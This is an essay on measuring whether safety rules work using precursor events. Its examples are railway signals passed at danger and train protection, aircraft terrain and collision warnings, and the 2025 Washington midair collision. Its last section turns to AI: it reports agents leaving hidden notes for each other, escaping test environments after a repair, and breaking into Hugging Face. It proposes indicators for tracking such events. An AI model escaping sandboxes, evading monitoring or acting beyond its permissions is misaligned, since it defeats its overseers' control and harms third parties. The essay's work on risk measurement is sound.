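Approaches are difficult to classify when the signal turns green before the train has stopped, because a SPAD is then no longer possible. In *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, Zhao, Stow and Harrison estimate each train's speed in these cases and check whether it had time to stop. They applied the method to 74 million approaches and found that about 5% of trains stopped at a red signal. The method correctly classified all 118 signals on a set of observed journeys, but the data covered only about half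 of the country's signalling areas.

The choice of denominator affects the trend as well as comparisons between trains. British trains ran 2.47 billion kilometres from 1997 to 2001 and 2.89 billion from 2012 to 2016, an increase of 17%. On a busier network, trains catch up with each other more often and probably meet more red signals per kilometre. If SPADs stayed level while train-kilometres rose by 17% and approaches to red signals rose by 30%, the SPAD rate would fall by 15% per train-kilometre and by 23% per approach to a red signal.

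Red-signal approaches are the better denominator for judging drivers, but using them can miss other safety improvements. If a railway rewrote its timetable so that trains met fewer red signals, SPADs would fall while the rate per approach stayed the same. Data on these approaches also start in 2014, too late to calculate the rate before TPWS.

### How much of the fall is measured

RSSB reported in 2009 that the risk of death to passengers in train accidents had fallen from 2.45 to 0.45 per ten billion passenger-kilometres since 2001. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) credits TPWS with a 60% reduction in a narrower group of risks. These and two other estimates cover different accidents and give credit to different things:

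| Source | Reduction | Which risk | What gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORR | About 80%, from March 2001 to September 2006 | SPADs | TPWS and other changes |
| RSSB (2009) | 82%, from 2001 to 2009 | Passenger deaths in all train accidents | Everything the industry did |
| RSSB (2024) | 60% | SPADs, speeding and collisions with buffer stops | TPWS |
| Evans | 39%, from 4.1 to 2.5 deaths a year | All deaths in collisions, derailments and overruns | TPWS |

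ORR's figure is the closest to a measurement because it is based on the scores given to actual SPADs. Analysts still had to judge how bad each collision would have been, and the baseline is short because scoring began only a year or two before TPWS.

Evans gives two figures for 2003, one without TPWS and one with it. Both are based on the accident record to the end of that year, so the difference between them must come from an assumption about how many accidents TPWS would prevent. The 60% figure also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without TPWS, because prevented collisions can't be counted.

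The passenger figures come from successive versions of RSSB's Safety Risk Model, which combines data on accidents and precursors with expert judgement to estimate the risk from about 130 kinds of event:

| Version published | Passenger deaths per ten billion passenger-km |
|---|---|
| July 2001 | 2.45 |
| February 2003 | 1.58 |
| January 2005 | 0.97 |
| August 2006 | 0.72 |
| May 2009 | 0.45 |

According to Evans, the model's estimates did not include TPWS until after the February 2003 version. By that version the estimate had already fallen by 0.87, 44% of the total decline, so TPWS cannot explain that part. The railway is also unlikely to have become a third safer in about 18 months, and Evans's own estimate, which uses only fatal accidents, stayed at 4.3 deaths a year over the same two versions. Changes to the model probably account for much of the early drop.

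The model has predicted more deaths than Evans estimates in every year for which he compares the two, by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.6. This excess matters for judging a rule because its size changed. Between 2001 and 2008 the model's estimate of deaths in collisions, derailments and overruns fell by 76%, from 11.3 to 2.7 a year, while Evans's fell by 53%, from 4.3 to 2.0. His method has the opposite weakness of responding slowly to a sudden drop in danger, because it fits a smooth curve to decades of accidents.

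No train collision, derailment or overrun killed anyone on these lines from 2008 to 2019. The model estimates roughly 2.5 deaths a year, or about 30 over those twelve years. At the historical average of four deaths per accident, that would mean seven or eight fatal accidents, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 1,000. The model could still be right if more of the risk comes from rare catastrophes. At an average of ten deaths per accident, the expected number of fatal accidents would be three, and the chance of none would be 5%. Evans's fitted curve also implies about three fatal accidents in that time, so his estimates may be somewhat high too.

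### What the fatal accidents show

Evans classifies every fatal accident since 1967 by whether ATP could have prevented it. The accidents it could not have prevented serve as a comparison group, because TPWS should have no effect on, for example, a derailment caused by a broken rail. From 1992 to 2001 there were four fatal accidents that ATP could have prevented and five that it could not. From 2002 to 2019 there were none that ATP could have prevented and two that it could not, the derailments at Potters Bar in 2002 and Grayrigg in 2007.

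Going from four to none looks like a success for TPWS. But suppose that both kinds of accident had become rarer at the same pace, for reasons unrelated to TPWS. The two later accidents would then be a random pair from the eleven in total, seven of which ATP could not have prevented. The chance that both came from those seven is

$\dfrac{7}{11} \times \dfrac{6}{10} = \dfrac{42}{110} \approx 38\%$

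We would therefore often see this result even if TPWS did nothing. Adding older accidents barely helps, because there are still only two accidents after 2001. With all 81 since 1967, the chance of such a result is 36%.

The longer record does contain a better clue. Evans separates SPADs that led a train into the path of another, which are the main target of TPWS, from other accidents that ATP could have prevented:

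| Years | Train-km (billions) | SPADs into another train's path | Other accidents ATP could have prevented | Accidents ATP could not have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1971 | 2.25 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| 1972–1976 | 2.18 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1977–1981 | 2.13 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1982–1986 | 1.99 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1991 | 2.15 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 1992–1996 | 2.13 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1997–2001 | 2.47 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
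| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Fatal accidents in which a train passed a red signal into another train's path continued at two or three every five years from 1967 to 2001, while every other kind of fatal accident became much rarer. None occurred from 2002 to 2019. At the old rate per train-kilometre, we would expect almost ten in that period, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 18,000.

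This makes it unlikely that the steady improvement in railway safety explains their disappearance, because that improvement had not reduced them in 35 years. But it does not show that TPWS was the cause. Anything else that began around 2000 and made SPADs rarer or less dangerous could explain the change equally well, and Ladbroke Grove gave the whole industry a reason to try such measures. The effect of TPWS cannot be separated from the effects of these other efforts using fatal accidents alone.

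Foreign railways provide only limited evidence of what would have happened in Britain without TPWS. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by about 6% a year in the European Union from 1990 to 2009, and train accidents fell at a similar rate in Japan from 1971 to 2006. The mix of causes in Europe seems to have stayed the same over the long term, according to a summary of Evans's work by PACTS, a British transport safety charity. A general decline is therefore plausible anywhere, but many European countries are a poor comparison because they were installing ATP of their own.

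### Other changes in the same years

The Regulations also banned Mark I carriages, an old design that relied on its underframe for strength. The ban began in 2003, or two years later for carriages modified to stop one from riding over another in a crash. A study of whether the Regulations as a whole saved lives can count the effects of the ban and automatic braking together, but anyone deciding whether to buy automatic brakes has to separate them.

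Fatal accidents are little help with that either. Those involving Mark I or older passenger trains killed an average of 5.0 people, compared with 4.3 for newer trains, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Train companies introduced professional driving policies and studied why drivers miss signals. These measures reduce the number of SPADs, while TPWS mostly makes each one less dangerous, so data on individual SPADs could separate the two effects. If better driving were the whole explanation, there would be fewer SPADs, but the train would run past the overlap in about the same share of them.

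After a broken rail derailed an express at Hatfield in 2000 and killed four people, the railway also renewed a great deal of track. Better track prevents derailments that ATP could not have prevented, so the fall in accidents in the comparison group partly reflects track renewal. If we treat the whole fall as general improvement, we underestimate the effect of TPWS.

A stronger test would use the date engineers fitted TPWS at each signal. TPWS covers about 40% of the network, mostly the more dangerous places such as junctions, and installation took about two years. An evaluator could check whether overruns became shorter at each signal just after it got TPWS, and whether they stayed the same at signals that never got it. This would compare each signal with its own past, because fitted and unfitted signals differ too much to compare directly. Hundreds of SPADs a year might be enough for this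 test, but two fatal accidents in 18 years are too few.

### Recent SPADs and slippery rails

There were 288 SPADs in the year to March 2024, close to the 293 of ten years earlier. RSSB classes 71 of the 288 as potentially significant or severe because they scored at least 16. That count is not comparable with the 16 SPADs counted in 2013/14, which had to score at least 20.

ORR reports that SPAD risk fell by about another 40% between 2006 and 2013, but RSSB finds that the decline has since levelled off. The number of SPADs rose for three years up to 2023/24, and the risk measure rose significantly in the last of those years because a few trains reached the conflict point. Weather may explain some of the variation. In spring and summer, each extra degree Celsius goes with about 2.5% more SPADs, so a summer five degrees warmer than the last would have about 13% more, even with no change in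 drivers or equipment.

Automatic brakes also depend on grip between wheel and rail. On 31 October 2021 a passenger train approached a red signal near Salisbury on rails coated with crushed leaves. The driver had already applied the emergency brake when TPWS triggered it too, but the wheels slid, and the train ran on to the junction and hit another train. Nobody died. The independent Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the driver had braked too late for such slippery rails and that the train's systems could not make up for the lack of grip.

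On 21 October 2024 a train slid through a passing loop at Talerddig in Wales and hit an oncoming train on the single track beyond. One passenger died. The line has the European Train Control System, a full form of automatic train protection that British railways plan to extend over the next 30 years or more. Early in their inquiry, investigators found that the hoses meant to drop sand on the rails to improve the sliding train's grip were blocked.

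Talerddig is hard to classify in the comparison of fatal accidents. Like a SPAD, it began with a train running past the point where it had to stop, but ATP was in use and did not prevent it. Another fatal accident happened in August 2020, when a train derailed on storm debris at Carmont in Scotland. ORR's *Annual Report of Health and Safety on Britain's Railways* discusses the lessons of Carmont alongside the risks of extreme weather. If we count both accidents as ones that ATP could not prevent, the 38% chance falls to 18%. If we instead count Talerddig with the SPADs, the run of years without a fatal SPAD has ended.

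In the earlier braking example, a train that passes a signal at 45 mph would need 667 metres to stop instead of 167 if leaves cut its braking rate from 1.2 to 0.3 metres per second squared. TPWS then gives much less protection, on the same days when drivers are more likely to overrun. Multiplying the yearly number of SPADs by an average chance of collision would miss this, so evaluators should estimate the chance separately for slippery rails.

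## Judging terrain-warning and collision-avoidance mandates in aviation

American rules require airliners to carry two warning systems, one for high ground and one for nearby aircraft. Both rely on the pilots to act, unlike TPWS, which applies a train's brakes whether or not the driver reacts. An evaluator therefore has to know how often pilots obey the warnings as well as how well the devices work. Evaluators also have no count of warnings from before the rules, because most aircraft had no device to give them.

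### Warnings of high ground

In a controlled flight into terrain, pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or water without realizing it is there. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system (GPWS).

GPWS uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly beneath it, so it cannot detect a mountain ahead. It sounds an alarm if the aircraft is sinking too fast for its height, if the ground below is rising quickly, or if the aircraft is low without its wheels or flaps set for landing. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 120 metres per second, 500 metres above a plain, toward a ridge that rises one metre for every two metres of distance. Once the aircraft crosses the foot of the ridge, its height above the ground shrinks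 by 60 metres per second, and it hits the slope about eight seconds later. The crew would have less warning than that, because the alarm takes a moment to register the rising ground.

In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia about 12 seconds after its GPWS alarm sounded, and 159 people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, then asked the FAA to examine a newer device, now called a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), and to require it if it worked. TAWS compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn the crew up to about a minute before a collision.

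Meanwhile, the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1992) had extended the older device to smaller aircraft, requiring it on all turbine-powered air taxis and commercial aircraft with ten or more seats, including propeller aircraft that the earlier rule had left out. The look-ahead rule, the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (TAWS, 2000), covers turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrain awareness and warning system* required airlines to have TAWS on any aircraft built after 29 March 2002, and on older aircraft by 29 March 2005.

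### Accidents that a warning could have prevented

Before issuing the rule, the FAA commissioned two studies from the Volpe center, a government transport research institute. The studies found that TAWS could have prevented 95–100% of the accidents they analysed, according to *SE001*, a report on how the rule came about.

Analysts get this figure by taking past crashes and working out when the device would have sounded and whether the crew would have had time to climb. This is good evidence that terrain accidents usually leave enough time for a warning, but weaker evidence of how many accidents the rule would prevent, because the device also has to be working and the crew has to react correctly. If a timely warning is possible in 97% of cases, the device works in 95% of those, and crews respond correctly to 90% of the warnings they get, the rule prevents about 83% of the accidents. That leaves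 17% unprevented, more than five times the 3% suggested by the hindsight figure.

Some aircraft with terrain-warning systems have still flown into the ground. In 2010, a Polish government jet descended through fog at Smolensk in Russia despite repeated terrain warnings, and all 96 people aboard died. In 2012, the pilots of a Sukhoi airliner on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the warnings, apparently because they thought the terrain map was wrong, and hit a mountain, killing 45 people.

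A UPS cargo jet crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013 despite having a terrain-warning system. Designers make these warnings less sensitive near runways to avoid false alarms, since every landing aircraft flies toward the ground. The jet's warning software was also out of date, and a newer version would have alerted the crew sooner.

### Comparing equipped with unequipped aircraft

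Comparing the crash rates of aircraft with and without the device avoids guessing how crews would have reacted. But the two groups usually differ in other ways. Under the American rules, for example, large jets got GPWS long before small propeller aircraft, which are more likely to serve airports in remote valleys without radar or precise landing guidance.

Suppose the device does nothing, and the risk of flying into terrain is 0.1 per million flights at easy airports and 2 per million at difficult ones.

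| | Flights to easy airports | Flights to difficult airports | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipped aircraft | 9 million | 1 million | 2.9 |
| Unequipped aircraft | 2 million | 8 million | 16.2 |

Equipped aircraft crash 82% less often, although the device is useless. Comparing flights to the same airports would remove the bias from differences in where the aircraft fly. It would not remove the bias from airlines that bought the device early because they were already more careful, and that probably trained their crews better too.

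The deadlines allow a fairer comparison. Between 2002 and 2005, airlines had to have TAWS on their newest aircraft but could still fly older ones without it. An evaluator could take older aircraft of the same model at the same airline and compare each one's flights before and after it got the device. Because crashes are far too rare for this, the evaluator could use flight recordings to count how often an aircraft came within, say, 30 seconds of hitting the ground away from a runway, and to measure how soon the crew climbed.

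If TAWS works as intended, crews should climb sooner, but as with SPADs under TPWS, the number of dangerous situations need not fall.

### Traffic and resolution advisories

The NTSB issued 116 recommendations on midair collisions between 1967 and 1987, and 11 of them called for a warning device in the cockpit. In 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) then required the device, known as TCAS. Airlines had until the end of 1991 to install the full version, TCAS II, on airliners with more than 30 seats, and Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993.

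TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, direction and height from the replies. If another aircraft may soon come too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory by announcing "Traffic, Traffic" and showing a symbol on a screen, so that the pilots look for the aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the devices coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

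Resolution advisories stop below about 900 feet above the ground on descent, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The limit prevents false alarms that aircraft waiting to take off used to set off in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of these alarms, but nobody lowered the limit.

### The risk ratio

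Collisions between airliners are too rare for a comparison of crash rates, so engineers estimate the benefit of TCAS by simulation. They search radar recordings for encounters in which two aircraft came fairly close. They use these encounters to build an encounter model, a set of probabilities for the speeds, heights, turns and climb rates of the two aircraft. A computer then draws many artificial encounters from the model and simulates each one with and without TCAS.

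In each run, the computer checks whether the two aircraft have a near collision, commonly defined in this work as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is

$R = \dfrac{\text{near-collision rate with the system}}{\text{near-collision rate without it}}$

A ratio of 1 means no benefit, and a ratio of 0.1 means that the system removes 90% of the risk. Suppose that a million simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near collisions without TCAS. With it, 160 of these still happen, and 40 encounters that would have ended safely now become near collisions because one aircraft moves into the other's path. The ratio is

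$R = \dfrac{160 + 40}{2{,}000} = 0.1$

It is worth reporting the 160 and the 40 separately, because engineers may have to change the instructions themselves to reduce the second number.

The simulation needs an assumption about the pilots. Engineers often assume that they begin to follow a resolution advisory within about five seconds. We can see how much this matters by keeping the ratio of 0.1 for crews who obey, using 1 for crews who ignore the advisory, and assuming that a crew who does the opposite triples the risk:

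| What the crews do | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| All obey | 0.10 |
| 80% obey, 20% ignore it | 0.28 |
| 50% obey, 50% ignore it | 0.55 |
| 80% obey, 15% ignore it, 5% do the opposite | 0.38 |

When a fifth of crews ignore the advisory, the risk is almost three times as high as when all crews obey. If a quarter of those crews do the opposite of the advisory instead of ignoring it, the risk ratio rises by another 0.10, which is as much as the whole ratio when all crews obey.

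The low-altitude limit matters in the same way. If a fifth of the collision risk arises below 900 feet, where TCAS gives no resolution advisories, the overall ratio is

$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$

and 71% of the remaining risk is below the limit. A successful mandate therefore leaves most of the danger where the device can't give pilots instructions.

Using simulations of the 2025 collision near Washington, investigators estimated that a newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, would have cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90% (a risk ratio below 0.1) if it could issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet, according to the NTSB. Fitting only the helicopter with a rotorcraft version, which is still in development, would have cut the risk by more than 50% (a risk ratio below 0.5). Both estimates cover only variations on one accident, so they can't be applied to American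 airspace as a whole. They also depend on the crews acting on the alerts.

### Checking the encounter model

Engineers can run enough simulated encounters that chance hardly affects the result, but more runs don't correct an error in the encounter model. To check the model, they can build it from some of the radar data and test whether it reproduces the rest, including how often aircraft pass within one mile, half a mile and so on. They can also compare the number of resolution advisories in the simulation with the number that real aircraft receive.

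As with extrapolating from near misses to road crashes, the checks are least reliable for the closest encounters, because radar records so few of them. In some recordings made after the mandate, pilots had already changed course because of TCAS. If engineers treated these tracks as encounters without TCAS, the baseline would already include some of its benefit, and they would underestimate its effect.

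Advisories are often hard to match to radar tracks. Ground receivers near Washington recorded 366 resolution advisories from April 2023 to March 2025, but MIT's Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of them. It was a helicopter in 56 of those cases, nearly always a police or medical one. Yet the NTSB also reports that 79% of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport were military. Military helicopters were probably harder to identify because some of them did not broadcast their positions. An analyst who counted only the identified cases could have concluded that military helicopters were not a problem.

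### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

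TCAS contributed to the collision even though it worked as designed. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed its instructions. But the DHL jet descended on a TCAS instruction just as the controller, who didn't know about the advisory, was sending the other aircraft down. If the DHL crew had stayed level, the controller's late instruction might have been enough to prevent the collision.

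A simulation in which crews either obey the advisory or do nothing would have left out this case. To include it, engineers would have to estimate how often controllers intervene in the last minute, how often their instruction contradicts the advisory, and which one the crew follows.

The Überlingen disaster happened after TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions, and a near miss 17 months earlier could have served as a warning. In January 2001 a controller mixed up two Japan Airlines jets and told the wrong one to descend. TCAS told that jet's crew to climb and the other crew to descend, but the first crew followed the controller and kept descending. The jets came very close, and about 100 people were injured when the first dived under the other. International rules now make it clearer that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller.

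### Finding a baseline when the rule installs the sensor

Comparing the number of resolution advisories before and after the TCAS mandate is a poor way to judge it. There were no advisories before airlines installed TCAS, and the number rose as they installed it, although the danger of collision presumably fell. Replacing GPWS with TAWS also distorts counts of terrain warnings, since a device that looks further ahead can give more warnings on the same flights.

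Radar archives can supply the missing baseline if they include tracks from before the rule. An evaluator runs one version of the TCAS software on the tracks from both periods, as with the FAA's software for detecting controllers' errors, and counts the advisories that pilots would have received. The old and new radars must also have measured positions with similar accuracy. Many transponders report height in steps of 100 feet, which makes it hard to tell whether two aircraft were 150 or 250 feet apart.

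When data from both periods are processed in the same way, the evaluator can separate two effects. The number of encounters that reach the alert threshold shows whether traffic became more dangerous before any TCAS alert. The share of those encounters that become near collisions shows whether pilots resolved more of them. TCAS should mainly change this share. An evaluator who looked only at the number of encounters might credit TCAS for the effect of a better route layout, or blame it for the effect of heavier traffic.

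Evaluators can also use airlines' flight recordings, combining the recorded positions with a terrain map to find out when TAWS would have warned the crew. A government program called ASIAS now holds digital data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million. But while nearly all flights with recorded data log resolution advisories, only about 42% log the less urgent traffic advisories, so an evaluator cannot recover most traffic advisories from the log alone.

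### The collision near Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet was approaching runway 33, a shorter runway used for about 7% of landings from the south. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on Route 4, which crossed beneath that approach.

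The route's maximum height near the airport was 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the river's eastern bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path to runway 33, and the gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew further out over the water. The helicopter was above its limit, and its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low. The controller asked whether its crew could see the jet. They said they could and took responsibility for keeping clear, but they were probably looking at another aircraft.

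TCAS on the jet gave a traffic advisory but no resolution advisory, because the jet was too low. For the same reason, it could not have given resolution advisories in earlier encounters during that part of the descent. From February 2020 to February 2025, flights near the airport received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257, so a regulator who judged airports by this rate would have thought Washington safer than average.

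### How many warnings there were

The number of precursor events depends heavily on the definition and the source of the data, as these figures from the NTSB show:

| Events near the airport | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than one nautical mile (about 6,100 feet) apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 390 |
| Less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 2.2 |
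| Traffic advisories caused by helicopters, from flight recordings | 2021–2024 | 111 |
| Resolution advisories caused by helicopters, from flight recordings | 2021–2024 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of such close calls | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 0.7 |

The first row totals 15,214 events and the second totals 85. All 85 involved arriving airliners. Airlines made 944,179 takeoffs and landings in the same period, so about 1 in 11,000 involved one of the closer events in the second row. The NTSB's table gives 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, which does not match the agency's own counts.

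Most of the 15,214 events were probably unremarkable, because a mile is a normal distance between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. The 85 are more worrying, and we can make a crude estimate of what they implied. Suppose that the two aircraft would touch if their centres passed within 75 feet horizontally and 20 feet vertically, and that the distances in the 85 events were spread evenly up to the limits. The chance of a collision per event would be

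$\dfrac{75}{1{,}500} \times \dfrac{20}{200} = \dfrac{1}{200}$

At 26 such events a year, we would expect a collision about every eight years. This estimate is too pessimistic, because pilots who see each other steer away before they come within a hundred feet, so the distances aren't spread evenly. But even if this prevented 95% of the collisions, there would still be one about every 150 years on a few miles of river at one airport. The FAA could have made this calculation before the accident and would have had good reason to look more closely at the route.

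Such numbers are easier to find after a crash. The 15,214 events alone don't show that Washington was more dangerous than other airports, because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter for comparing airports. A fairer test would rank every airport by the same measure, using only data from before 2025, and check whether Washington came near the top.

We have better evidence that someone could have foreseen the accident. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. Members did not recall senior managers explaining why the FAA did not adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for places on the ground.

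### Data that nobody used to judge the risk

The FAA's computers scanned radar data for risky encounters and flagged 874 near the airport from June 2022 to May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Checking for broken rules would miss much of the danger here, because helicopter crews were allowed to pass close to a jet if they said they could see it.

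Other organisations had only parts of the record. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, could see its own pilots' reports and TCAS data, but not the FAA's radar counts. The Army didn't know that its helicopters often flew too high, because it did not monitor their flight data for safety and its near-miss system contained no reports from the Washington area. Radar data from the 13 months up to the accident later showed that 260 of 523 helicopter flights through that section of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at some point.

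Crews without TCAS often never find out that they have triggered a resolution advisory in another aircraft. This information sometimes helped when it reached someone who could act on it. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered advisories in airliners.

The FAA had enough data to detect the danger, so requiring more reports would not by itself have prevented the collision. The agency needed someone responsible for estimating the risk on each route, and a risk threshold at which it had to change the route or explain publicly why not. An evaluator should therefore treat a rule that only requires data collection as unproven until the data lead to a change in how aircraft fly.

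### Findings and new rules

In January 2026 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the control tower's heavy workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. It made 50 recommendations, including that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and tell operators promptly when their aircraft have been involved in one.

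The FAA removed the section of Route 4 near the airport from its charts in March 2025 and restricted the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. Radar data could show fairly quickly whether these changes worked. From 2018 to early 2025, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of an airliner an average of 5.6 times a month. By the earlier square-root formula, eight or nine months of data before and after the changes would be enough to detect a halving of that rate if the events were independent.

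However, an evaluator should count every helicopter in a fixed area around the airport, not just the ones on those two routes. Once the FAA deletes part of a route, a route-based count would record no encounters there, even if helicopters still fly over the same stretch of river. The count should also allow for changes in helicopter and airliner traffic, because the number of chance encounters grows roughly with the product of the two. If both rise by 10%, we would expect 21% more encounters.

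Congress has been debating a wider rule on ADS-B. Since 2020, aircraft in most busy American airspace have had to broadcast their position every second, a function called ADS-B Out. The FAA does not require them to have ADS-B In, which receives these broadcasts and can show pilots nearby traffic. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that a Senate bill on the subject fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, and that the House later passed its own version by 396 to 10. Families of the collision victims objected that the House bill relied on technology that was not yet ready for the market.

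On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transport committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that already have ADS-B Out, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and the agreement was not yet law.

An evaluator of this rule would have a better baseline than the FAA had for TCAS, because archives of ADS-B broadcasts go back years. But the helicopter in the collision was not broadcasting its position. If a new law makes military aircraft broadcast theirs, the archives will begin to include encounters that used to be missing, so the count could rise even as the airspace becomes safer. Radar did track the helicopter, so radar is the better source for comparing the years before and after the law.

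## Finding precursor events for AI disasters

Regulators of reactors, railways and airliners could start from past accidents and work back to the events that led to them. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on that scale, so anyone evaluating an AI safety rule has to start from disasters that seem possible and look for events that could lead to them. Some real examples come from 2026, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, broke into computers without permission several times.

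### Three paths to disaster

According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four high-risk domains: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. We can't easily tell at what point manipulation would become a disaster, but we can write down a path to disaster for the most discussed cases in the other three domains.

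1. **Cyberattack.** An agent, or a person directing one, breaks into a computer system and spreads to others. It reaches something that many people depend on, such as a hospital network or a widely installed program, and does serious damage before defenders can stop it.
2. **Biological weapon.** Someone who wants to cause an epidemic asks a model for help, and its safeguards fail. The answer supplies knowledge the person lacked, and the person makes and releases a pathogen.
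3. **Loss of control.** Agents act outside their instructions, evade monitoring and keep running where the developer cannot shut them down. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the research organisation assessed the risk of such a "rogue deployment" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

A break-in by an agent acting on its own lies on both the first and third paths. An evaluator can estimate a separate conditional probability of disaster for each path, as long as each possible disaster belongs to only one path.

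### Five candidate indicators

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Actions outside an agent's instructions or permissions | Agent-hours | Developers and companies that use agents | Better monitoring finds more of them |
| Escapes from test environments | Runs in which an agent gets out | Runs in environments meant to be closed | Developers and outside testers | One faulty environment can cause many escapes |
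| Safeguard failures in standard tests | Dangerous requests that get a useful answer | All dangerous requests in the test | Developers and outside testers | Developers may train models on the test questions |
| Time to detection and notification | Days from the first action until someone notices, and until those affected know | Number of incidents | Developers and victims | Incidents that nobody detects have no recorded delay |
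| Capability ahead of safeguards | Days a model runs with a dangerous capability but without the required safeguards | All days that models with that capability run | Developers | Developers can test late or move the threshold |

The first two indicators belong to the cyberattack and loss-of-control paths. The last two bear on all three paths.

For biological weapons, safeguard tests may be the best indicator available, because a developer can see what a person asks but not what the person does afterwards. But the failure rate for single requests is a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model gives a useful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, and a new rule cuts this to 1%. If each attempt is independent, a person who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one useful answer before the rule and an 87% chance after it. If the developer closes the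 account after ten attempts, the chances are 18% and 10%. So an evaluator also needs to know how quickly developers block people who keep asking.

The last indicator resembles the nuclear calculation for broken safety equipment, in which risk builds up while the equipment is unavailable. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a case from its own work. It had let agents use the open internet during hacking tests, which seemed an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

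### Blocked tasks as a measure of exposure

Agent-hours are a natural denominator for the rate of precursor events, but they may be as crude as train miles were for signals passed at danger. Agents seem most likely to break rules when they cannot finish a task by permitted means, and agent-hours don't measure how often that happens.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat before July's attack on the company Hugging Face had usually received an impossible task by mistake. In AISI's tests, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

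If a developer removed all the impossible tasks from its tests, unauthorised actions per agent-hour would fall, even though the agents would be just as likely to break rules when stuck. The rate per blocked task would stay the same, but it leaves out unauthorised actions by agents that weren't blocked. Some of AISI's agents broke out of their assigned task even when they had everything they needed to solve it, so neither rate is enough on its own.

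### How the Hugging Face breach developed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes a series of earlier events.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in an internal software store, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call team advised them that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face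 disclosed it.

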